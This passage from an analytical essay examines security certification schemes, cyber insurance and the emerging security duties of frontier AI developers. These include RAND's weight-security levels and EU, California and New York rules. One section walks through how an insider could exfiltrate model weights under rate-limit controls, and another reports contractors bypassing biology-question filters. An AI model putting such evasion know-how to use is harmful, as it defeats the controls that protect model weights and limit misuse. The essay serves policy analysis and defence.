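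The researchers then hired six scanning services like ordinary customers. After each scan they fixed only what the service insisted on and asked for another, until the shop passed. Four of the services were on the card industry's approved list. Two of these used the same scanning technology, so the researchers reported them together:

| Scanning service | Yearly price | Detectable flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
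|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Approved, two services with the same technology | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 18 |
| Approved | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| Not approved | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | $804 | 7 | 25 |

All six services passed a shop that still had serious flaws. None noticed that it sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, or that an attacker could run database commands through the login form. All six detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, but four did not require a fix.

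The prices illustrate the lemons problem well. One customer would have paid $2,995 for the scan that another got for $495. A shop that only wants to stay in business also has little reason to look for the strictest scanner, because the strictest required 21 fixes and the most lenient required 3. Six services are a small sample of the 97 companies on the approved list at the time, but the researchers picked ones that looked reputable.

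They also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real online shops and found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have kept them from passing. The researchers assumed that the shops had passed their scans, since banks require it, but could not confirm this for each one. The most common flaw that shops have to fix, by far, was a missing check on scripts loaded from other websites. It affected 63 percent of the shops, but an attacker can exploit it only by tampering with one of those scripts. More direct dangers were rarer. About 14 percent of the shops could send sensitive information unencrypted, and 5 percent (59 shops) exposed a database to the internet, which any competent scanner should catch.

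### Why untrustworthy firms may want a certificate more

A lenient scanner passes firms that should fail. When certificates are voluntary, lenient checks can also attract untrustworthy applicants. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a badge on its website because customers already trust it, while a dubious one gains a lot. Careful checks would force the dubious shop to reform or fail, but without them both shops can buy the badge for the same price, and the dubious one has more reason to. Economists call this adverse selection, and the standard example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to be ill.

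Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this effect among websites with a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified sites' privacy practices. He judged the sites' real behaviour using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a different email address to see which sites led to junk mail, and installed programs from the sites to check them for spyware.

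Edelman found in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 percent of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. These percentages imply that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have it. One holder in January 2006 was Direct Revenue, which made advertising software that reinstalled itself after removal, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

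TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But a certifier can reject 12 percent of applicants and still certify a bad group if enough bad sites apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, whereas TRUSTe promised only that sites followed certain privacy rules, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of honesty. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

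TRUSTe's enforcement record supports Edelman. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the yearly re-checks it advertised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some users are slow to learn to ignore it, so dubious sites can benefit for years from the reputation that early, honest members gave it. The result doesn't hold for every voluntary seal. A competing programme, BBBOnline, was somewhat stricter, and its seal was a mildly good sign that a site was trustworthy.

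Adverse selection matters less when certification is mandatory. Every shop that takes cards has to satisfy its bank, so honest and careless shops both apply. The main concern is then whether the assessor can tell them apart.

### Does Cyber Essentials work?

Cyber Essentials has more evidence behind it than most schemes. In 2015 a team at Lancaster University took a sample of known vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet and tested them on networks like those of small firms. The networks resisted 99 percent of them with the scheme's five controls in place and none without the controls.

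This is good evidence that the controls work when they are installed properly. It doesn't show that certified firms keep them in place all year. The comparison with having no controls also overstates the benefit of certification, because many uncertified firms have a firewall and install updates. The scheme is not designed to stop skilled attackers who have chosen a particular target.

A government-commissioned study, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among the holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Such opinions are weak evidence that the controls work. Certification bodies sent most of the invitations to holders, so satisfied customers may have been more likely to respond. Organisations without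 a certificate were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators took as a sign of overconfidence.

The most quoted figure is that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, gave it in her speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and concluded, "In short, Cyber Essentials is working." An earlier official figure, from 2022 claims, was 80 percent among organisations with the same insurance policy.

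Much of this gap could be due to selection. Suppose careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 firms a year, careless firms make 10, and the certificate itself has no effect. If 90 percent of certified firms are careful but only 10 percent of the others are, certified firms will make 1.9 claims per 1,000 and the others 9.1, a gap of 79 percent. A gap of 92 percent is harder to reach through selection alone. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless firms would have to make claims 12.5 times as often as the careful ones.

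Certified firms seem to be more careful to begin with. They rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate, and most thought it highly likely that they would have installed the controls anyway. Firm size may bias comparisons with uncertified firms in the opposite direction, making the scheme look worse than it is, because large firms are both more attractive targets and more likely to be certified. About 31 percent of large British businesses hold a certificate, compared with 0.2 percent of the smallest.

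Selection therefore probably explains much of the 92 percent, though the Lancaster test makes it unlikely to explain all of it. In the survey, 35 percent of holders had first got their certificate mainly because a government contract required it. These firms chose the contract rather than the certificate, so comparing their claims with those of similar firms would remove much of the selection effect.

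The minister also said that organisations which require their suppliers to hold a certificate have fewer incidents through those suppliers. The evaluation published the same day gives little support to this claim. Only 8 percent of holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57 percent said it was too difficult to tell.

Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

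The survey also included 53 organisations that held the broader ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent of them said they met only some of the five basic controls. With so few answers, the true share could easily be 30 or 55 percent. But the finding fits the design of ISO 27001, which checks how a company manages risk and leaves most of the technical choices to the company.

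### Breaches at certified firms

Several of the largest known breaches happened at firms that had been found to meet security standards. Heartland, an American card processor, passed its card industry audit before intruders stole data on about 130 million cards in 2008. In 2013 thieves took 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, which was on record as compliant. In 2017 intruders took personal data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. MarketWatch later reported that a unit of EY, Equifax's financial auditor, had certified the company under ISO 27001, an information security standard.

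Thousands of certified firms weren't breached, and nobody knows how many would have been without the standards, so these cases can't show that certificates are useless. They do show that the breached company can end up paying rather than its certifier. Target agreed to pay more than $100 million to Visa, Mastercard and the banks behind the cards. Two banks also sued Trustwave, the security company that they said had certified Target, but dropped the case within days.

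Assessors and standards bodies reply that a certificate covers only certain systems at a certain time. A SOC 2 report on a payroll service doesn't have to cover the office computers of the company that runs it, and an auditor who visits in March can't know that an engineer will open the database to the internet in June. Verizon, which also assesses companies against the card standard, reported that in 2019 only 28 percent of the organisations it studied still met the whole standard at an interim check after being certified.

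Visa went further in 2009, when one of its executives said that no breached company had ever been found compliant at the time of the breach. This may well be correct, but it is a poor defence of the audits. An investigator who arrives after a theft knows where to look and can nearly always find an unmet requirement. A bank needs to know before the theft which shops are safe. If every breached firm had fallen out of compliance while many still held a valid audit pass, the bank could learn little from a pass about which firms were still compliant.

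Customers can deal with part of this themselves by reading the report. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises them to check its scope, the rigor of the tests and the auditor's findings. Many customers just file the report because they obtained it only to meet a contract requirement.

### Reports without tests

Some assessors seem to have barely checked what they certified. In 2010 the FTC charged ControlScan, an American security company, with giving websites its security seals after little or no verification. The company settled, and its founder gave up $102,000.

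The best-known recent case concerns Delve, a startup that sold software to speed up SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work and reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous former client, writing as DeepDelver, accused it in *Delve* (2026) of inventing evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions and sending the reports to firms that signed without checking. The founders denied this and called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, removed the company from its directory.

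The accusations rest largely on leaked documents. Cyber Matters' blog post *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports had essentially the same text, including the same grammatical mistakes, with a different company name. All 259 of the Type II reports stated that the company had had no security incidents. The post describes this as extremely unlikely, but the odds depend on how common incidents are. The chance of none in 259 companies would be about two in a million if each had a 5 percent chance of an incident, and about 7 percent if each had a 1 percent chance, which is conceivable for small startups over a few months. Auditors' conclusions were also allegedly in place before the client had described its own systems, which is harder to explain innocently.

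Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Auditors do use templates, and identical wording alone does not prove fraud. But the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2, does not accept templates for the substance of the work. Under its guidance for reviewers, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm's work does not meet professional standards if its reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

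Some of Delve's customers moved to competitors, including LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models. Attackers had put malware into the open-source version of LiteLLM's software, which even an honest audit might not have prevented. TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports that LiteLLM planned to get certified again with another platform and an independent auditor.

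The pressures behind the case affect many companies. Dozens of software vendors now promise SOC 2 reports in weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Auditors welcome the vendors' tools, which save work by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems. But most vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so they refer customers to accountants, often small firms, who may sign large numbers of reports. An accountant who depends on one vendor for business has another reason to be quick and agreeable. The larger accounting firms that make this complaint have their own interest in it, because they are losing customers to the vendors.

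US accounting firms, including those that do SOC 2 audits, undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine samples of their work. But copied text looks like ordinary text to a reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file. In May 2026, the AICPA told reviewers that a single file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may now compare about five reports from different partners in the firm, which makes mass copying much easier to catch. However, the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor, and the peer reviewers are still other accountants.

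### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer has a better reason to be strict, because it pays when a firm it has approved suffers a loss. American insurers acted on this incentive in 1894, when fires from electric light bulbs led them to set up a joint laboratory, later called Underwriters' Laboratories. It began approving security products in 1913.

*Assurance and Sustainability* says such laboratories' incentives are only somewhat aligned with safety, since much of their income comes from test fees. Their standards can also go out of date. In 2000 a laboratory might have required a lock to resist picking for ten minutes without testing whether a burglar could "bump" it open with a specially cut key. By 2010 bumping had become a major threat. Laboratories in some countries, such as Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved. American ones appear more reluctant, perhaps because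 they fear lawsuits.

Many researchers and officials hoped that cyber insurers would do the same for computer security. An insurer could inspect a firm before covering it, charge less if the firm had good controls and refuse to cover it if it had none. The insurer would learn from claims which controls work and update its requirements faster than a legislature could. It would also counter the moral hazard that insurance creates.

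Insurers did little of this for years. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues collected more than 100 American cyber insurance policies for a study published in 2019. They found that many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price on the firm's revenue and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for the firm's security controls.

Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore were doubtful in their 2020 article, *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* They saw the most promise in the help that insurers arrange after an attack, such as lawyers and investigators, and much less in insurers' influence on security beforehand. Competition is a large part of the problem, because an insurer that demands an inspection and costly new controls will lose the customer to one that sends a two-page form. Stricter terms pay off only if they reduce claims enough to make up for the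 lost business, and insurers didn't have the data to know whether they would.

Ransomware made cyber insurance less profitable. Claims and related legal costs on American cyber policies rose to 73 percent of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42 percent over the previous five years, according to the rating agency Fitch. That left little once insurers had paid their staff and brokers. By the last quarter of 2021, prices in the United States were 130 percent higher than a year before, according to the insurance broker Marsh. Insurers also cut the amounts they would cover and began to require specific controls, especially multifactor authentication and backups that an intruder can't reach. Firms that had ignored such advice for years now had to follow it or go without cover.

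Insurers still mostly relied on customers' own statements about their security. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had signed a statement that it used multifactor authentication, but according to Travelers it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy. The threat of losing cover may make other firms answer insurers' questions more carefully, but Travelers checked this company's statement only after the attack.

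Prices have fallen since 2023 as losses eased and more insurers competed for business. This kind of market made Woods and Moore sceptical, because insurers competing for customers are under pressure to require less of them. So far, insurers have largely kept their main technical requirements.

Some insurers check security more cheaply by scanning their customers' systems from the internet. The card industry uses similar scans, but an insurer that misses an exposed database may have to pay for the breach. Insurers can also scan all year and warn customers when new vulnerabilities appear.

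### What claims data show about controls

Insurers now have enough claims data to compare firms with and without particular controls. In 2023 Marsh matched its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later incidents. Firms that used automated tools to apply secure settings to their computers were about one sixth as likely to have an incident as firms that didn't. Those that fixed serious vulnerabilities within seven days were half as likely, though only 24 percent of firms did this. Multifactor authentication, the control insurers had pushed hardest, made less difference than many expected. It helped only when a firm used it for all remote access, all administrators and all sensitive data, and then cut the likelihood of an incident by only about 30 percent.

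Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' systems, found that firms with a certain type of Cisco firewall device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. This finding is useful because the insurer can detect the device without asking the customer.

Adam reports a much larger number in *Quantifying ROI*, an article from the security company Sophos. Insurance claims in the study were on average 97.5 percent smaller for organisations that paid an outside team to watch their systems for intruders than for those that used only protective software on their computers. Someone who notices an attack at night can plausibly limit the damage. But Sophos commissioned the study and sells this kind of monitoring, and firms that buy it probably differ from others in many ways.

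All of these comparisons have the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials figure. A firm that patches within a week is likely to be well run, so copying its patching schedule may bring only part of the benefit. The Marsh study also relied on what firms reported about themselves. Still, two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses support secure settings and fast updates. Both did well in Marsh's data, and both are among the five Cyber Essentials controls, which did well in the Lancaster test.

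Insurers collect data and make demands only about the losses they cover. A firm's policy may pay for its lawyers, its lost sales and some lawsuits, but not for most of the harm to others, so insurance corrects the externality only as far as the law makes the firm liable. Insurers also avoid losses that could bankrupt them. Since the end of March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the largest market for specialist insurance, has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. Insurers pay no claims for excluded attacks, so they have no financial reason to ask whether their customers could withstand them.

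## 2023 to 2026: The first security duties for AI developers

The first security duties that AI developers accepted were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to a list of commitments with the White House. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, invest in safeguards against insider threats, have outsiders test their models and make it easier for people to report vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity teams had used all of these measures for years. Eight more companies joined that September. No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

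### Companies write their own rules

Some developers then published more detailed frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A framework names dangerous capabilities and describes the protections the company intends to have in place once a model reaches them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one such capability is significantly helping someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. The protections include securing such a model's weights against theft.

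A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The electricity industry had a similar problem with careless members and asked Congress for binding rules. Anthropic likewise recommends that third parties oversee all frontier developers.

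That argument may be right, but it shows how little a voluntary framework binds the company that wrote it. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

### What the US government took from cybersecurity

In March 2024 the NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, published a review of how to hold AI developers accountable. It had asked the public what cybersecurity and privacy rules could contribute, and the replies fell into three groups. Some people thought those rules were a poor model for AI. Others thought the rules already covered AI. USTelecom, a trade association, pointed out that years of legal interpretation had made cybersecurity practice predictable for companies. A third group wanted to adapt existing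 tools and suggested yearly audits against standards such as ISO 27001. Anthropic and Microsoft, also in this group, proposed red-teaming, in which a company has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses.

The NTIA mostly agreed with the third group. It concluded that federal policy should make some measures compulsory, depending on the risk. Existing rules fit much of a developer's business, since its email and payroll systems are like those of other companies. But a regulator could not learn from an ISO 27001 certificate alone how many employees can copy the weights.

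The review also identified a law that makes voluntary promises partly enforceable. Over two decades the Federal Trade Commission had brought dozens of cases over data security and privacy, some against companies whose practices did not match their public statements. It often required those companies to undergo outside audits. A developer that publishes a false description of its security could face the same kind of case.

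### RAND's five levels

Promising to protect model weights leaves open how much protection is enough. RAND (2024) proposed a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 specialists from governments, security firms and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should usually stop:

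| Level | Attackers | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor authentication; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; physical login keys; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | No direct copying of weights, even by authorised staff; two independent layers of security |
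| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers; eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. SL3 adds the 110 requirements for American defence contractors, and SL4 adds the strictest FedRAMP standards for cloud services.

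The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels therefore reflect informed judgement that nobody has tested by experiment. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* made a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level.

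The scale covers only the theft of weights. A developer could reach SL5 and still sell a chatbot that follows malicious instructions on a web page. The scale also leaves out the theft of know-how, such as the documents that Linwei Ding took from Google. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five parallel levels for protecting know-how. This is harder than protecting weights in one respect, because an employee can give away some insights in a brief conversation.

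### An insider tries to copy the weights

Suppose a researcher decides to sell a model whose weights fill one terabyte. At SL2 the researcher probably has access to them, since the whole development team may. The weights have to stay on servers, and the researcher must log in with a physical key. But researchers may copy the weights to another server for work, so making a copy looks normal. The researcher can then try to move the copy out of the company in pieces. The company keeps a log that nobody can edit and may be able to use it to identify the thief, but perhaps only after the weights are gone. RAND says that SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, and that they are one of the biggest risks at that level.

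At SL3 the researcher can no longer read the weight files directly. RAND suggests, for example, a server that runs the researcher's code on the weights but returns no more than 400 kilobytes of results an hour. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 285 years. A thief could cut that to about 71 years by storing each weight less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 16, and would probably still have a good model.

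RAND also describes a more convenient version, in which up to 50 accounts may each take out a gigabyte a month. A researcher with one account would need almost 21 years to leak the compressed model, but someone who controlled all 50 would need five months. This version therefore depends much more on the company noticing unusual traffic, which SL3 also requires it to monitor.

Making a full copy openly requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and only 20 people may have the ability to do it. This still leaves a gap, because up to 50 people may work freely with the weights on a computer cut off from all networks, and one of them could try to smuggle a storage device out of the room.

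These controls slow down honest researchers too. Much of the popular software for debugging models or studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so it does not fit RAND's approved arrangements for connected computers. Some of the specialists insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unjustified.

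### What developers say they have reached

Developers rarely state their RAND security level. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that no public statement of it exists and that outsiders have to estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article by attacksurfaceai, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, but this is one commentator's opinion, not the result of an inspection.

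Anthropic has published an unusual amount of detail. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company adopted its "ASL-3" standard for the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2026) also keeps an up-to-date policy page with its plans for the standard. These plans include research tools that work without direct access to the weights, approval by more than one person for any access, and decoy weight files to expose intruders.

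Despite its similar name, ASL-3 covers fewer attackers than RAND's SL3. In May 2025, the month it activated the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The researcher in the example might now fall outside ASL-3, whereas SL3 is meant to guard against such a person.

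In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or could automate AI research, the policy recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4. This is one of the recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following alone. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, Anthropic (2026) says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". That is honest, since attackers improve, but it means outsiders have no specific level of protection to hold the company to.

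The roadmap's history also shows how hard the top security levels are to reach. Anthropic planned to study what its work would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks. *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 Anthropic moved the first deadline from May to September and had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the lost productivity, but had done little on the matching physical security. It now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon.

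Other developers have published less. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a review by ailabwatch, reports that Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4 for different capabilities. It complains that the framework lacks detail and stresses that these levels are only recommendations. OpenAI's April 2025 framework described security controls for models of "high" capability but had not yet specified any for the "critical" level above it.

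Protecting a model's weights well does not prevent every kind of unauthorised access. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the usual blocks on dangerous biology questions.

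### The rules that now apply

By December 2026 several of these promises had counterparts in law:

| Rule | Who is covered | Security duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Mostly the provider; national authorities can investigate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
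| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | An adequate level of protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights | The state's Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
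| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, possibly more for repeat violations |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Suppliers of AI to the Defense Department | Follow a security framework that the department has to write | For the department to settle | Set through contracts |
| UK code of practice and its European successor | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Thirteen principles for securing AI | Nobody, unless a customer asks | None |

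The EU and both American states also require reports of serious incidents.

### Europe: an adequate level of protection

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is one of the first laws to name attacks that are specific to AI. Under the Act, an AI system is "high-risk" if, for example, employers use it to choose between job applicants or it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to make the model fail.

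Most providers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance, as makers of ordinary products do under the Cyber Resilience Act. They can also use a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, which creates a legal presumption that the system meets the parts of Article 15 it covers. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

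Article 55 affects frontier developers more directly and has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Commission has been able to fine providers for violations since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

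The word "adequate" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while those that don't must still comply and show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

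Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and the goal must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. The code then lists measures such as a register of everywhere the weights are stored, strong encryption, limits on who can access the weights, background checks and tests of the defences. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code therefore combines a prescriptive standard with an outcome-based one, much like the better American regimes for critical industries.

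The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little dangerous capability from stealing the exempt model.

Signatories still have a lot of freedom, because the code does not require a particular RAND level. A company could set a security goal that excludes the intelligence services of large states if it can argue that they are not an expected threat, and the AI Office has to judge that argument. American inspectors had to make the same kind of judgment about chemical plants, but they could usually examine an actual plant and had long experience of how such plants fail.

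### California and New York: publishing a plan

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the Legislature's official digest, these companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The company must review the framework every year.

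The act requires the company to describe its security practices but sets no minimum standard for them. However, it penalises a company that breaks its own framework, so the framework becomes binding once published.

Suppose one developer publishes a framework with SL2 controls and follows it exactly. A rival promises SL3 controls, including a limit of 100 people with access to the weights, but gives access to 120. California could fine the rival but not the first developer, although the rival's weights are much harder to steal. The fine might be small, because it depends on how serious the violation is. Under Article 55, the Commission could instead find the first developer's protection inadequate and the rival's adequate.

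A company that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to promise little or to be vague. The SolarWinds ruling created a similar incentive for listed companies. Developers can also keep more ambitious plans in a separate document. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Promises made outside those compliance frameworks still carry some risk, because SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

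Publication lets customers, journalists and legislators compare companies' plans. It also means the state does not have to set a fixed level of security, which would require deciding which controls are right for a technology that changes every few months. But Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that companies can redact a framework to protect their cybersecurity, so the public may not see the most useful details. Employees are then the most likely to know that a company has broken its plan. The act strengthens protection for those who raise concerns, according to United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

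In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised this requirement in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it would have let the state act against a company that failed to protect the public, whatever the company's plan said. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The final text, signed on 27 March 2026, instead closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2027.

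Sources differ on the penalty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while the governor's December 2025 announcement had mentioned up to $3 million for repeat violations. Either sum is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue, compared with 3 percent under the EU act.

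New York's law may still prove stricter in practice because of who enforces it. It gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department may seek a similar leading role in AI (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California has no equivalent regulator. An agency there reports each year on whether the state's law needs updating, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this process cannot easily keep the law up to date.

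### Defence suppliers and voluntary standards

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, and to put them into its contracts. The framework must address insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and model theft, with stricter requirements where the risk is higher. It binds only companies that do business with the department.

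Congress wanted the department to build on existing schemes such as CMMC where it could. Because the department has suspended CMMC's outside assessments, it may end up relying on self-assessment for AI suppliers as well.

On 31 January 2025, the British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and include training staff, keeping track of models and data, securing the supply chain and testing before release. The code assigns separate duties to the developers who build a system, the organisations that operate it and those that control its data. This division matters for prompt injection, for example, because a developer can make a model more resistant but only the operator decides which files and accounts the model can reach.

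ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. Neither document is legally binding by itself, but a voluntary standard can gain legal force through laws like California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a developer writes that it follows EN 304 223 and then does not, the state's Attorney General can treat the failure as a violation of the law.

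## 2023 to 2026: Where AI differs from the systems that cybersecurity rules were made for

Protecting a model's weights from theft takes the same encryption, access controls and staff vetting that protect a bank's records. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, lists measures of this kind, including stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor can test whether one employee can copy the weights by asking an employee to try.

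Cybersecurity's methods for judging products assume that engineers can find and fix a flaw, that someone has written down what the product should do, and that the product behaves the same way in a test as in use. None of these assumptions fully holds for a large AI model, so an auditor has a much harder job judging whether the model will ever leak a user's files or help someone build a weapon.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

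Microsoft has a team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary flaw that the team found in a video-processing service. The service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common component for handling video, so an attacker could reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. Engineers installed a newer version and isolated the component.

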